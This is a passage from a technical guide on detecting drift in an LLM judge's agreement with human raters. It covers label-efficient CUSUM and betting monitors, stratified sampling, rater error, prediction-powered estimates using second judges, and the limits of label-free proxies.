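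For yes-or-no labels with a well-measured and steady baseline, a calibrated CUSUM therefore detects drift a day sooner than e-SR, which has little advantage to offset the delay. With numeric gaps, or a disagreement rate that varies below a known ceiling, e-SR still takes the extra day but provides a guarantee that is hard to get from simulation. Both methods are limited to the information in the labels, though prediction-powered versions of these bets add a model's guesses.

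## Where to spend a small budget of human labels

The monitors described so far use 20 random labels every day, whether or not anything looks wrong. If the judge stays sound for a year, the operator pays for 7,300 labels that only confirm this. Some of that money could instead go to labeling the periods, topics or items where a label is more informative.

### Skipping labels while the evidence is low

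Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, studied monitors, such as battery-powered sensors, that decide before each observation whether to take it. They assume that the change comes at a random time with a known distribution, so the monitor can calculate the probability that it has already happened. The monitor raises an alarm when this probability passes an upper threshold and stops taking observations when it falls below a lower one. During a pause, the probability slowly rises as time passes, until observation resumes. This rule took up to 70% fewer observations before the change than a monitor that took them all, and its detection delay stayed within 10% of that monitor's.

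Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, adapted the idea to CUSUM, which needs no such distribution. Their version works like the ordinary running sum until a label takes it below zero. Instead of resetting the sum, the monitor leaves it there and skips items, adding a fixed amount μ for each one until the sum is back at zero:

items skipped = (distance below zero) / μ, rounded up

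A label that takes the sum far below zero is good evidence that the judge is unchanged, so it earns a longer pause. The operator sets the average saving through μ:

share of items labelled ≈ μ / (μ + average fall per label at the baseline)

In the running example, the average fall is 0.0298. An agreement when the sum is at zero lowers it to −0.125. With μ = 0.032, the monitor skips the next four of the 20 items drawn each day, and people label about half of the items overall. With μ = 0.0105, it skips the next 12, and people label about a quarter.

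Skipping also makes false alarms rarer, because the sum cannot climb during a pause, so the operator can lower the threshold and still have one false alarm a year. The next table gives approximate delays for a sudden decline to 25%, with thresholds adjusted this way.

| Labels a day before the decline | Skipping when evidence is low | Skipping at random |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.6 days | 6.6 days |
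| 10 | 7 days | 11 days |
| 5 | 9 days | 18 days |

Random skipping is slow because it continues at the same rate after the judge declines. Under the evidence-based rule, the sum dips below zero only about eight more times after the decline. Each dip causes a pause of four items, so skipping delays detection by about 30 items, or a day and a half, and the lower threshold makes up most of that delay.

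Simulations by Banerjee and Veeravalli show the same pattern for normally distributed data. Using half of the observations added little delay, while using a quarter added a delay of about six observations. They also proved that the added delay stays bounded as false alarms become rarer.

Like CUSUM, the rule must be designed for a specified decline. Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control*, design it for the least favourable change, the one that produces the weakest evidence among those the operator wants to catch. With yes-or-no labels, that is again the smallest decline worth acting on. On public health data, their monitor detected the onset of a pandemic almost as well as one that skipped no observations.

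The rule is difficult to apply in practice because the operator must have each item's human label before deciding whether to label the next item. If labels come back a day later, the operator can decide only once a day, which is a coarser way to save labels.

### Labelling old items after a warning

The operator of a judge can store every item with the verdict the judge gave at the time, and people can label it weeks later. Skipping a label is therefore less risky than skipping a sensor reading, which can't be recovered later. The operator can also investigate a warning without waiting for new data.

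Suppose the CUSUM gives a warning at a threshold of about 2.8, which an unchanged judge crosses roughly once every 600 labels, or once a month. After each warning, people label 200 more items from the latest day. They will disagree with an unchanged judge on about 30 of these items and with a judge that has declined on about 50. If the operator confirms the alarm at 38 or more disagreements, an unchanged judge fails the check about 7% of the time, or slightly less than one false alarm a year. A judge that has declined fails it 98% of the time.

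The warning comes an average of 3.2 days after the decline. If the extra labelling takes a day, the operator has an answer in a little over four days instead of 6.6. Checking false warnings takes about 2,400 labels a year, a third more than the normal budget. Spreading the same labels evenly over the year would shorten the delay only to about 5.2 days.

Labelling stored items also helps the operator find the change point and decide which verdicts to recheck. To favour one starting date over another by 20 to 1, the operator needs a log-likelihood ratio of ln 20, or 3.0, which takes 90 to 100 labels from the days between the two dates. At 20 labels a day, the starting date is therefore uncertain by four or five days. Labelling another 80 stored items from each doubtful day narrows this to about one day, which requires 800 extra labels if ten days are in doubt.

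Raters should see old and new items mixed together, without dates. That way, a recent change in the raters' own standards affects both groups equally and can't be mistaken for a decline in the judge.

### Letting unlabelled data request the labels

Research on concept drift has produced a similar two-stage design that uses unlabelled data for the warning. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) monitors how uncertain a classifier is about each new item. When the average uncertainty rises by more than chance would explain, the method requests labels for a block of items on each side of the suspected change. It then trains a classifier on one block and tests it on the other. If this produces far more errors than repeating the procedure on random shuffles of the same items, the method confirms the change.

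This method used between 13% and 35% of the labels on seven of eight artificial datasets. On USENET1, a real dataset, it found every change with 31% of the labels, while DDM used all the labels and found three quarters of the changes.

In the eighth artificial dataset, the correct labels changed but the distribution of the items did not. The method requested no labels and missed every change, although detectors that used all the labels did well. A second stage can remove false alarms but cannot recover a change that the first stage missed. The method would also miss the drift if a judge began to misapply its rubric while remaining as confident as before.

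CDSeer, a method developed with the telecommunications company Ericsson, collects labels without waiting for a trigger. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, describe how it works:

1. It groups recent items into clusters of similar ones.
2. An expert labels one item from each cluster.
3. An algorithm spreads these labels to neighbouring items and trains an "inspector" model on the result.
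4. A Page-Hinkley test monitors how often the inspector and the deployed model differ.

CDSeer needed labels for 0.6% to 0.8% of items. On Ericsson's own router data, it used 0.6%, compared with 48.1% for ECHO, an earlier method that requests labels according to the classifier's confidence. Both found all the changes, but 71% of CDSeer's alarms were correct, compared with 14% of ECHO's. A Page-Hinkley test with every label raised no false alarms on these data but found half of the changes. CDSeer's alarms were correct less often than the Page-Hinkley test's on all six datasets in this comparison.

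The baseline for these savings is labelling every item. At 2,000 items a day, 13% to 35% would be 260 to 700 labels a day, and 0.6% would be 12. The running example already labels only 1% of items, so even CDSeer's rate would save it little. Spreading labels to neighbours also assumes that similar items should get the same verdict. This is doubtful for a judge, since two nearly identical clinical notes can differ in a single omission that makes one unsafe.

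Pham and colleagues also let the expert replace a requested item with another from the same cluster that is easier to label, which suits busy experts. But if the easier items are also the ones the judge gets right, the labels will make the judge look better than it is.

### Uncertain items give a biased picture

Many operators would prefer to send people the items on which the judge seems unsure, because those contain more mistakes. Suppose the judge is unsure about a fifth of the items, and a decline affects only the items on which it is confident:

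| Items | Share of traffic | Disagreement at acceptance | Disagreement after the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge unsure | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Judge confident | 80% | 8.75% | 21.25% |
| All items | 100% | 15% | 25% |

An operator who labels only the items the judge is unsure about measures 40% disagreement both before and after the judge gets worse. This figure also overstates the judge's overall disagreement rate. Labelling only the items the judge flagged as failures is also misleading, because it reveals the items the judge flagged wrongly but not the failures it missed.

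Labelling some of each kind is not enough either. With ten labels a day from each group, the raw disagreement rate at acceptance is 24.4%. To correct this, the operator divides each result by the probability π with which that item was chosen:

estimated rate = (1 / N) × sum of x / π over the labelled items

N is the number of items that day, and x is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement. An item with a 1% chance of selection appears in the sum 1% of the time and counts 100 times when it does, so its average contribution is exactly x. In the example, each unsure item has a selection probability of 10/400 and a weight of 40, and each confident item has a selection probability of 10/1,600 and a weight of 160. The four disagreements expected among the sampled unsure items contribute 160, and the 0.875 expected among the sampled confident items contribute 140. Dividing the total of 300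 by the 2,000 items gives the correct disagreement rate of 15%.

The correction requires every item to have some chance of selection, and it becomes erratic when that chance is tiny. If an item has a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection, a single disagreement on it raises that day's estimate by 100 percentage points. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) describes a common remedy, which is to blend the uncertainty-based probability with a constant one. The paper's estimator also uses a model's prediction for every item, but the weighting works the same way.

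Even with correct weights, targeting uncertain items may improve precision only a little. In the example, the most precise split is about six unsure and 14 confident items a day, because the confident group is much larger. With the groups weighted by their share of traffic, these 20 labels give an estimate as precise as 24 random labels would. An even split of ten and ten is only as precise as 21 random labels.

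Sfyraki and Wang found a similarly small benefit on real data. They estimated averages from a post-election survey, politeness ratings and wine reviews, and compared a half-and-half blend with a constant sampling rate. The confidence intervals were about equally wide, and the constant rate sometimes gave slightly narrower ones. They also showed that if the sampling probability may depend on past results but not on the current item, the best choice is the highest constant rate the budget allows.

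That theorem doesn't rule out gains from looking at the current item. *Near-Exponential Savings for Population Mean Estimation with Active Learning* gives an error bound that becomes very small when the available information almost determines the label. In *Prediction--Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues combine targeted labels with predictions and report lower variance than random sampling on regression benchmarks. An operator can expect such gains only if something known in advance predicts where the judge and human will differ, but a drifting judge may start to fail on new kinds of items.

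The simplest arrangement is to keep a random sample of human labels for the monitor and budget separately for targeted labels. The targeted labels can show what kinds of mistakes the judge makes, but they are not counted in the disagreement rate.

### Declines confined to one topic

Even with a random sample, an operator who looks only at the overall disagreement rate can miss a serious decline. Suppose one topic makes up a tenth of the traffic, and its disagreement rate rises from 15% to 45%. The overall rate rises only to 18%. The CUSUM designed for 25% takes about 970 labels, or 49 days, to detect that change.

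A separate CUSUM for each topic avoids this dilution, although each receives only two labels a day. The operator could allow the pooled chart one false alarm every two years and ten topic charts one more between them over the same period. A topic chart designed for a rise to 45% then needs roughly 28 labels from its topic to detect that rise, which takes two weeks. The pooled chart still detects a general decline to 25% in 7.6 days.

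*Who Drifted* tested this kind of design with an expensive, strong AI judge in place of human labels. A cheap judge scored every item, and the monitor sent only a sample to the strong judge. In the simulated decline, answers to creative requests became less helpful, and the cheap judge overrated these worsened answers. The stratified monitor ran a separate betting process for each of 30 combinations of topic and quality criterion, while the pooled monitor ignored topics. Each run had 1,200 items, and the decline started at item 300.

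| Monitor | Share sent to the strong judge | Cost | Mild declines missed | Severe declines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 20% | 0.33 | 100% | 68% |
| Pooled | 30% | 0.43 | 100% | 58% |
| Stratified | 20% | 0.33 | 50% | 12% |
| Stratified | 30% | 0.43 | 28% | 5% |
| Stratified | 10%, rising with the evidence | 0.28 | 53% | 22% |

Costs are expressed as a fraction of the cost of sending every item to the strong judge, including 0.125 for the cheap judge. The pooled monitor never detected a mild decline. The stratified monitor detected one in only half of the runs, at a third of the full cost. When it did, it took a median of about 660 items at the 20% rate. Scoring every item with the strong judge took a median of 327 items and missed only 2% of the mild declines.

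In the last row of the table, the sampling rate depends on the wealth of the betting process, W:

sampling rate = 10% + 90% × W / (alarm threshold)

On mild declines, this rule roughly tied with a fixed rate of 20%. The miss rates were 53% and 50%, a difference of only two runs out of 60. This rule used slightly fewer labels but was slower, with a median of 706 items. This may be partly because the labeling rate responds late. With an alarm threshold of 300, the rate has risen only from 10% to 19% when wealth reaches 30, although the process is already 60% of the way to an alarm on a logarithmic scale.

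*Who Drifted* relates this tie to Sfyraki and Wang's work, which it says proves that uncertainty-driven sampling is asymptotically no better than a fixed budget. That overstates the theorem, which covers only rules that ignore the current item and applies to estimating a fixed average, not detecting a change. In change detection, varying the sampling rate can save labels during quiet periods, as the skipping version of CUSUM does. The rising rate also saved labels before any decline, with label use of 0.24 compared with 0.33 for the fixed rate.

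Rules that relied on the cheap judge's scores did worse. One rule sent items to the strong judge when the cheap judge's score was near the pass mark. It found the declines but sampled so much that the cost rose to almost 0.9. Another rule predicted how much evidence each item would add. Because the cheap judge scored items too high, the prediction was always zero and the sampling rate stayed at its minimum.

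Once one topic looks suspicious, the operator can also move labels from the other topics to it. Yi and Yang (2025), in *Change detection with adaptive sampling for binary responses*, studied this for two production lines with yes-or-no results, where only one line had changed. Their method sends most samples to the line with stronger evidence of a change but reserves a minimum share for the other. With a total of 20 or more samples, it was more likely to detect the change than an equal split.

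In the running example, increasing the suspect topic's labels from two to ten a day halfway to the alarm would shorten the second week of waiting to about a day and a half. Moving labels between topics doesn't bias the topic charts, as long as the labeled items within each topic are still chosen at random. But the pooled rate then needs to be weighted by each topic's share of the traffic.

### The price of human error

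Until now, the running example has treated every human label as correct. Suppose instead that 15% and 25% are the rates at which the judge departs from the correct verdict, and that a human labeller is wrong 10% of the time. Assume also that the labeller's errors are independent of the judge's. The two then differ if exactly one of them is wrong:

visible disagreement = d × (1 − e) + (1 − d) × e

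Here d is the judge's error rate and e is the labeller's. When e is 10%, the visible rate is 22% before the decline and 30% after it. The ten-point change shrinks to eight points, and the labels are noisier because the baseline is closer to 50%. The information per label therefore drops from 0.0338 to 0.0173, and by the delay law the delay nearly doubles, from 263 labels to 514.

If the raters err independently, a majority vote of three reduces the error to 2.8%, the probability that two or three of them are wrong (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). The visible rates are then 17.0% and 26.4%. The operator could save effort by asking a third rater only when the first two disagree, which happens on 18% of items.

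The next table compares these arrangements. The last column uses calibrated thresholds, with one false alarm a year and 20 labels a day.

| Labelling | Information per item | Items by the delay law | Labels by the delay law | Calibrated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, no errors | 0.0338 | 263 | 263 | 6.6 days |
| One rater, 10% errors | 0.0173 | 514 | 514 | 11 days |
| Majority of three | 0.0280 | 318 | 953 | 17 days |
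| Third rater only to break a tie | 0.0280 | 318 | 693 | 14 days |

An operator with a fixed budget can therefore detect a decline better with one label on each of many items than with three labels on each of a few. Netflix collects at least three verdicts on each of about 300 texts a week. Under the assumptions here, 900 texts with one verdict each would give almost twice as much information about a change in the disagreement rate. Several raters per item are still worthwhile when each label has to be right, as in a benchmark that the operator will use for months.

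Assuming that raters make errors independently overstates the benefit of a majority vote. Difficult items tend to mislead several raters at once, and if all three always made the same mistakes, the second and third labels would add nothing. Raters may also make the same mistakes as the judge. A fluent answer with a false claim can fool both, and the item then counts as an agreement. Adding raters won't reveal the error if the claim fools them too, but a specialist or a check against the source material might.

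The operator also has to collect the baseline labels and later labels in the same way. Switching from one rater to a majority of three lowers the visible disagreement rate of an unchanged judge from 22% to 17%. If the judge's true error rate rose from 15% to 20% at the same time, the visible disagreement rate would be 21.7%, almost the same as before the switch.

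## Combining a few human labels with many model guesses

In the running example, people label 20 of the day's 2,000 items, and the other 1,980 add nothing to the estimate of the disagreement rate. Another model could guess, for every item, whether a person would disagree with the judge. These guesses are easy to collect but often wrong. Prediction-powered inference includes them in the estimate and uses the human labels to remove the bias the guesses introduce.

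### Guess first, then correct

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the method, which needs no assumptions about the model that supplies the guesses. For an average, the estimate has two parts:

estimated rate = average of g over the unlabelled items + average of (x − g) over the labelled items

As before, x is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, and g is the model's guess of x. The first part is precise because it covers many items, but it has the model's bias. The second part estimates that bias from the labelled items and corrects for it.

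Suppose the model predicts that people would disagree with the judge on 20% of a day's unlabelled items. On the 20 labelled items, it predicts five disagreements, but people disagree with the judge on three. The model's predictions are too high by two in 20, or ten percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 20% − 10% = 10%. The labels alone would have given 15%. The corrected estimate is lower because the labelled sample happened to contain a larger share of predicted disagreements (25%) than the rest of the day's traffic (20%).

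The estimate is unbiased however bad the model's guesses are, even if they are random or always the opposite of the truth. People label a random sample, so the expected guess is the same for labelled and unlabelled items. The formula adds this expected guess once and subtracts it once, which leaves only the average of x. But the operator must run the same version of the model on both groups. The model also must not have learned from the labels used to correct it, because its errors would then look smaller than they are.

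### How many labels a guess saves

A bad guess adds no bias, but it can add noise. A later version of the method, PPI++, therefore gives the guesses a weight w:

estimated rate = average of x + w × (average of g over the unlabelled items − average of g over the labelled items)

With w = 1 this is the original formula, and with w = 0 it ignores the guesses. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out what the guesses are worth. If unlabelled items are plentiful, the variance of the estimate is the following quantity divided by the number of labels:

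σₓ² + w²σ_g² − 2w × cov(x, g)

This variance is smallest at w = cov(x, g) / σ_g², and its minimum is σₓ²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between guess and truth. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves a quarter of the labels, and a correlation of 0.8 saves 64%. By a rough calculation, the delay of a CUSUM that uses the daily estimates would fall from 6.6 days to a little over five at a correlation of 0.5 and about three at 0.8.

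The operator doesn't need guesses for all 2,000 items. Chen and colleagues found that the gain levels off at about 10 to 20 unlabelled items per label, which would be 200 to 400 items a day for an operator with 20 daily labels. They also found their formulas least reliable below about 25 labels, so the operator should pool several days of labels before relying on the predicted savings.

Correlation is a stricter standard than accuracy. In the running example, a model that always predicts agreement is right on 85% of the items, but it saves no human labels because its guesses never vary. A model that catches 60% of the disagreements and wrongly flags 10% of the agreements is only slightly more accurate, at 85.5%, but its correlation of 0.47 reduces the number of human labels needed by 22%.

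The savings shrink when the outcome is rare. If an operator is tracking missed safety failures that occur on 2% of items, a model with the same two error rates saves only 5%. Chen and colleagues found this with skin images that had a melanoma rate of 1.8%. Their best model reduced the required labels from 1,334 to 1,296. For average blood pressure, a model that explained about a quarter of the variation reduced them from 187 to 142.

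### Who guesses where the judge is wrong

In most published uses, the judge supplies the guesses. In Kim's (2026) *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, a judge rates every output and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings for the types of output where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. The aim is to estimate the quality of the product.

An operator monitoring the judge itself wants to know how often it disagrees with people. The judge's own verdicts can't serve as the guesses of the human verdicts, because the predicted disagreement would then be zero on every item. The guesses have to come from another source, such as a second judge or a model trained to predict the first judge's errors.

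If a second judge also passes or fails each item, the guess is whether the two judges differ. How useful this guess is depends on how often they make the same mistakes. The next table assumes that each judge disagrees with people on 15% of items. The first column gives the correlation between the two judges' errors, and the fourth gives ρ, the correlation between the guess and the truth.

| Correlation of the judges' errors | Disagreements caught | Agreements wrongly flagged | ρ | Labels saved |
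|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 15% | 0.57 | 33% |
| 0.21 | 67% | 12% | 0.49 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 7.5% | 0.37 | 14% |

The middle row is the most realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which together gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even those from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. The most accurate second judge is not always the most useful one, so the operator should compare candidates by their ρ on the acceptance labels.

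The weight given to the model guesses also matters. In the middle row, the best weight is 0.44, and full weight would give the estimate 16% more variance than using the human labels alone.

A trained error predictor could do better, but it would have to be very accurate. For example, it would reach a correlation of 0.8 if it caught 85% of the disagreements and wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the agreements. At 20 labels a day, a month provides only about 90 disagreements to train it on, and these would include no examples of a kind of mistake that begins later.

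### When both judges drift together

The hardest case for a second judge is a decline that affects both judges. Suppose the first judge starts to misjudge another tenth of the items, which raises its disagreement with people to 25%. The second judge may still get those items right, or it may make the same new mistakes. The table starts from an error correlation of 0.21 and shows the average correction at full weight, except in the last row, which keeps the weight of 0.44 chosen before the decline.

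| | Before | Only the first judge declines | Both decline together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge and human differ | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| The two judges differ | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Average correction from the labels | −5 points | −5 points | +5 points |
| Average estimate | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| Labels saved | 24% | 37% | 7% |

If both judges decline together, they differ from each other exactly as often as before, so an operator who looked only at the guesses would notice nothing. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same problem. When models consistently share errors, there are no contradictions to detect, and error estimates based on agreement between models fail. The prediction-powered estimate still rises to 25%, because the correction comes from human labels, but the operator loses most of the saving in labels.

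Choosing a second judge of a different type may not prevent this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of scoring model and found that their errors were correlated too.

An unbiased estimate can still cause frequent false alarms. Suppose an update makes the second judge's verdicts random while the first judge stays the same. With the old weight, the estimate is still correct on average, but its variance is about 1.8 times what the operator assumed when calibrating the CUSUM. False alarms then come roughly every two months instead of once a year. The operator can reduce these extra alarms by recalculating the weight regularly, or use an anytime-valid monitor, whose guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the guesses.

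### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They took Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which monitors the average error since launch, and replaced its labelled averages with prediction-powered estimates. They calculate each step's weight from only the previous 60 steps, because a weight that depended on the current labels could bias the estimate.

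In their main language-model experiment, they monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step provided one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones, for which another model supplied the answers. From step 200 they mixed in harder questions, and the true average error since launch crossed the limit at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for labels alone. Better guessers brought the alarm forward:

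| Model supplying the guesses | Alarm with a fixed weight of 1 | Alarm with an adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | step 528 | step 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | step 519 | step 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | step 492 | step 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | step 486 | step 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | step 461 | step 450 |

An alarm at step 500 shortens the delay, measured from step 280, by 12%, and using GPT-4.1 shortens it by about a third. Each step uses one label, so these reductions amount to 30 and 80 labels, or a day and a half and four days in the running example. The experiment also favours the method by checking a small model with a much stronger one, which can answer questions the small one gets wrong. An operator who already uses a strong judge may have no better model to check it with.

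The gain is modest partly because the average since launch still includes the good results from the first 200 steps, no matter how accurate the guesses are.

The second reason is that the confidence bound needs data within fixed limits. A labelled average always lies between 0 and 1, but a prediction-powered estimate with weight w can lie anywhere from −w to 1 + w. The monitor has to rescale this wider range to fit between 0 and 1, which shrinks the signal as well as the noise. With w = 1, a ten-point rise in errors becomes a rise of 3.3 points. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues show that the guesses shorten the delay only if they reduce the variance enough to make up for this.

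Their approximate formula shows how much this matters for the second judge described above. Suppose the first judge is already at 25% when monitoring begins, the limit is 15%, and the operator allows a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm. With the best tuning of the bound for each case, detection takes about 151 labels without the second judge's guesses. If only the first judge has declined, adding the guesses shortens this to 140, although they reduce the variance by 37%. If both judges have declined together, the guesses lengthen the delay to 175 labels.

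Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could guess its own errors. On images that gradually became noisier, they used an image classifier's confidence and got an alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for labels alone. A judge that reports its confidence could provide guesses in the same way, at no extra cost. These guesses would help little if the judge began to make confident mistakes.

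### Simulations with a reliable guesser

The Python library GLIDE includes this monitor. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* describes 250 simulated streams, each with 100 batches of 160 items and 40 human labels per batch. The true error rate was 30%, the limit was 35%, and the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm was 20%. Computing a new confidence interval after every batch pushed the share of streams with a false alarm above 20% before the streams ended. The anytime-valid monitors, with and without model guesses, produced almost no false alarms.

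In a second set of simulations, the error rate jumped by 12.5 to 22.5 percentage points at batch 25. The monitor that used guesses detected the jump more often and sooner than the one without them, at every size of jump. But the conditions favoured the monitor that used guesses. The correlation between guess and truth was 0.85, which would save 54% of the labels even with only three unlabelled items per label. The correlation stayed at 0.85 after the jump, and the average guess rose in step with the true rate, so the simulations do not test what happens when drift makes the guesses worse.

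A gradual decline takes much longer to detect. In GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a judge checks 100 simulated conversations a week for false statements by a chatbot, and people review 20 of them. The limit for the rate of false statements is 30%. After week 15, the true rate climbs from 28% towards 63% over 30 weeks. The average since launch passes the limit in week 25, but the alarm comes only in week 38, when the current rate is about 55%. Separate weekly tests raise their first alarm in week 10, before the true rate starts to climb.

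This delay occurred even with a correlation of 0.7 and a lenient permitted false-alarm probability of 30%. *Monitors*, the GLIDE library's guide, attributes such delays to the inertia of the running average and suggests averaging only the most recent batches.

### Betting on guessed labels

The betting monitors described earlier can use guesses too. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, let the gambler bet on every item. If an item has no label, the guess stands in for the outcome. If it has one, the payoff corrects for the guess. With e(x) for the ordinary multiplier, 1 + λ(x − 0.15), and π for the probability that people label the item, the wealth is multiplied by:

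unlabelled item: e(g)

labelled item: [e(x) − (1 − π) × e(g)] / π

Averaged over the chance of labelling, the two cases give exactly e(x). The gambler therefore still can't expect a profit from an unchanged judge, however bad the guesses are. For example, with π = 1% and a bet of λ = 0.005, the multipliers are:

| Item | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled, guessed disagreement | 1.004 |
| Unlabelled, guessed agreement | 0.9993 |
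| Labelled, disagreement that the guess missed | 1.50 |
| Labelled, agreement guessed as a disagreement | 0.50 |

The gambler can't place large bets when labels are scarce, because one wrong model guess could make the gambler's wealth negative. Csillag and colleagues require the labelling probability to be at least 1 − a/b, where a and b are the smallest and largest values of the ordinary multiplier. With the best bet for a decline to 25%, λ = 0.784, people would have to label 47% of the items. If they label only 1%, as in the running example, the bet can be at most about 0.01. The gambler makes up for the smaller bets by placing 2,000 a day instead of 20.

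An e-detector can use these multipliers without losing its guarantee, but its threshold must account for how often a new betting process starts. For a rate of one false alarm a year, the threshold is 730,000 if a process starts at every item and 365 if one starts each morning.

Csillag and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts types of forest cover. A second model learned to predict the first one's errors and was updated with each new label. In one test, with labels for about 0.5% of items, they gradually corrupted the true labels to imitate drift. The prediction-powered monitor detected the change much sooner than one that used only the labels. A monitor that used the second model's guesses without correction raised an alarm even earlier, but before the error rate had crossed the limit.

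In their change-point experiment, they switched about 21% of the labels from a point 30% of the way through the stream, and the share then rose to 36%. The method started a new confidence sequence at every step. It located the change accurately when it used model guesses as well as labels, but raised no alarm with labels alone. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single stream with a large, sudden change. It doesn't establish how long the method takes to detect a change on average, or how it would handle a rise from 15% to 25%.

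Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, note that prediction-powered methods help mainly when unlabelled items are plentiful and the guesses are fairly accurate. Their alternative bets directly on the predictions and gains power even from weak guesses and few unlabelled items. However, to test the overall disagreement rate, it must assume that the relationship between guess and truth stays fixed. A second judge supplying the guesses would have to keep flagging the same shares of true disagreements and true agreements. If an update made the second judge differ from the first more often, the test could raise an alarm even though the first judge had not changed.

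## Warning signs that need no human labels

Prediction-powered methods need human labels to correct a model's guesses. An operator can also compute statistics without labels, from the 2,000 items that the judge scores each day. A proxy is one such statistic that the operator hopes will change when agreement changes. Proxies can react within a day because they draw on 100 times as many items as the human labels do. But there is one kind of decline that no proxy can detect.

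### The decline that no proxy can detect

Let x be an item, j the judge's verdict on it, and y the verdict a person would give. A proxy can depend only on x and j. Suppose people adopt a stricter standard while the items and the judge stay the same:

1. The change affects only how y depends on x.
2. The items and the judge's verdicts keep the same distribution, and so does every statistic computed from them.
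3. A monitor of those statistics is therefore just as likely to raise an alarm by any given day as it would be if people's standard had not changed.

If the monitor gives one false alarm a year, it will also take about a year to raise an alarm after this decline, and the decline will not have caused that alarm.

In the running example, suppose people pass 70% of items. The judge gives the wrong verdict on 15% of the items they pass and 15% of those they fail. The next table compares two changes:

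| Items a day | At acceptance | People become stricter | The product improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 1,400 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Judge passes | 1,280 | 1,280 | 1,420 |
| Judge and people differ | 300 (15%) | 500 (25%) | 300 (15%) |

When people become stricter, they begin to fail answers that cite no source. This affects 200 items a day that both they and the judge used to pass. Disagreement between people and the judge reaches 25%, but the judge still passes the same 1,280 items with the same confidence.

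The improved product leads to the opposite error, a false alarm. The judge is as accurate as before, but its pass rate rises from 64% to 71%. That rise is more than six standard errors of one day's pass rate, so a monitor of the scores would raise an alarm at once.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in the correct labels alone "real drift" and a change in the items alone "virtual drift". Without labels, a monitor can detect only virtual drift or a mixture of the two. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) checked this on a credit-scoring dataset of 1.37 million loans. When only the relationship between borrowers' details and outcomes changed, its four label-free proxies stayed exactly the same in every time window. Proxies computed without labels cannot detect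 such a change, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

False alarms from harmless changes are common in practice. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) criticises unlabelled detectors for reacting to any change in the data, whether or not it affects the model's performance, so that people waste labels checking the alarms. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test for a changed distribution was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered operationally. A judge's operator would have the same problem, because at 60,000 verdicts a month, a change of one percentage point in the pass rate from one month to the next is 3.6 standard errors.

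An operator who rewrites the guidelines knows when the change happened and can measure a new baseline. A slow shift in the raters' habits has no recorded date, so operators can detect it only by continuing to collect human labels.

### What each proxy can detect

Other declines do affect the unlabelled data, but each proxy reveals only some of them:

| Proxy | Change it can reveal | Decline it can miss |
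|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the judge's scores | The judge becomes stricter or more lenient | New mistakes in both directions cancel out |
| The judge's confidence | More items are borderline | The judge makes confident mistakes |
| Consistency on repeated runs | Verdicts become more random | The judge repeats the same mistake |
| Disagreement with a second judge | One judge changes alone | Both judges make the same new mistakes |
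| Disagreement with a student model | Items become unfamiliar, or the judge changes | The student copies the judge's mistakes |
| Learned error predictor | Items of a known difficult kind become more common | A new kind of mistake appears |

**Score distribution.** A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. It divides the scores into ranges and adds up the following quantity over all of them:

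(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

For the improved product, with pass and fail as the two ranges, the PSI is 0.022. An operator who followed the common rule of thumb that values above 0.2 indicate drift would miss a shift that a significance test detects within a day. The operator can't tell from either result whether agreement changed. If the judge wrongly passed another 100 items a day and wrongly failed another 100, disagreement would rise to 25% but the pass rate would stay at 64%.

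**Confidence.** If a judge reports a probability that each verdict is right, one minus that probability estimates its chance of being wrong. This estimate is accurate only if the judge is well calibrated, meaning verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Solozobov cites evidence that calibration breaks down under severe drift.

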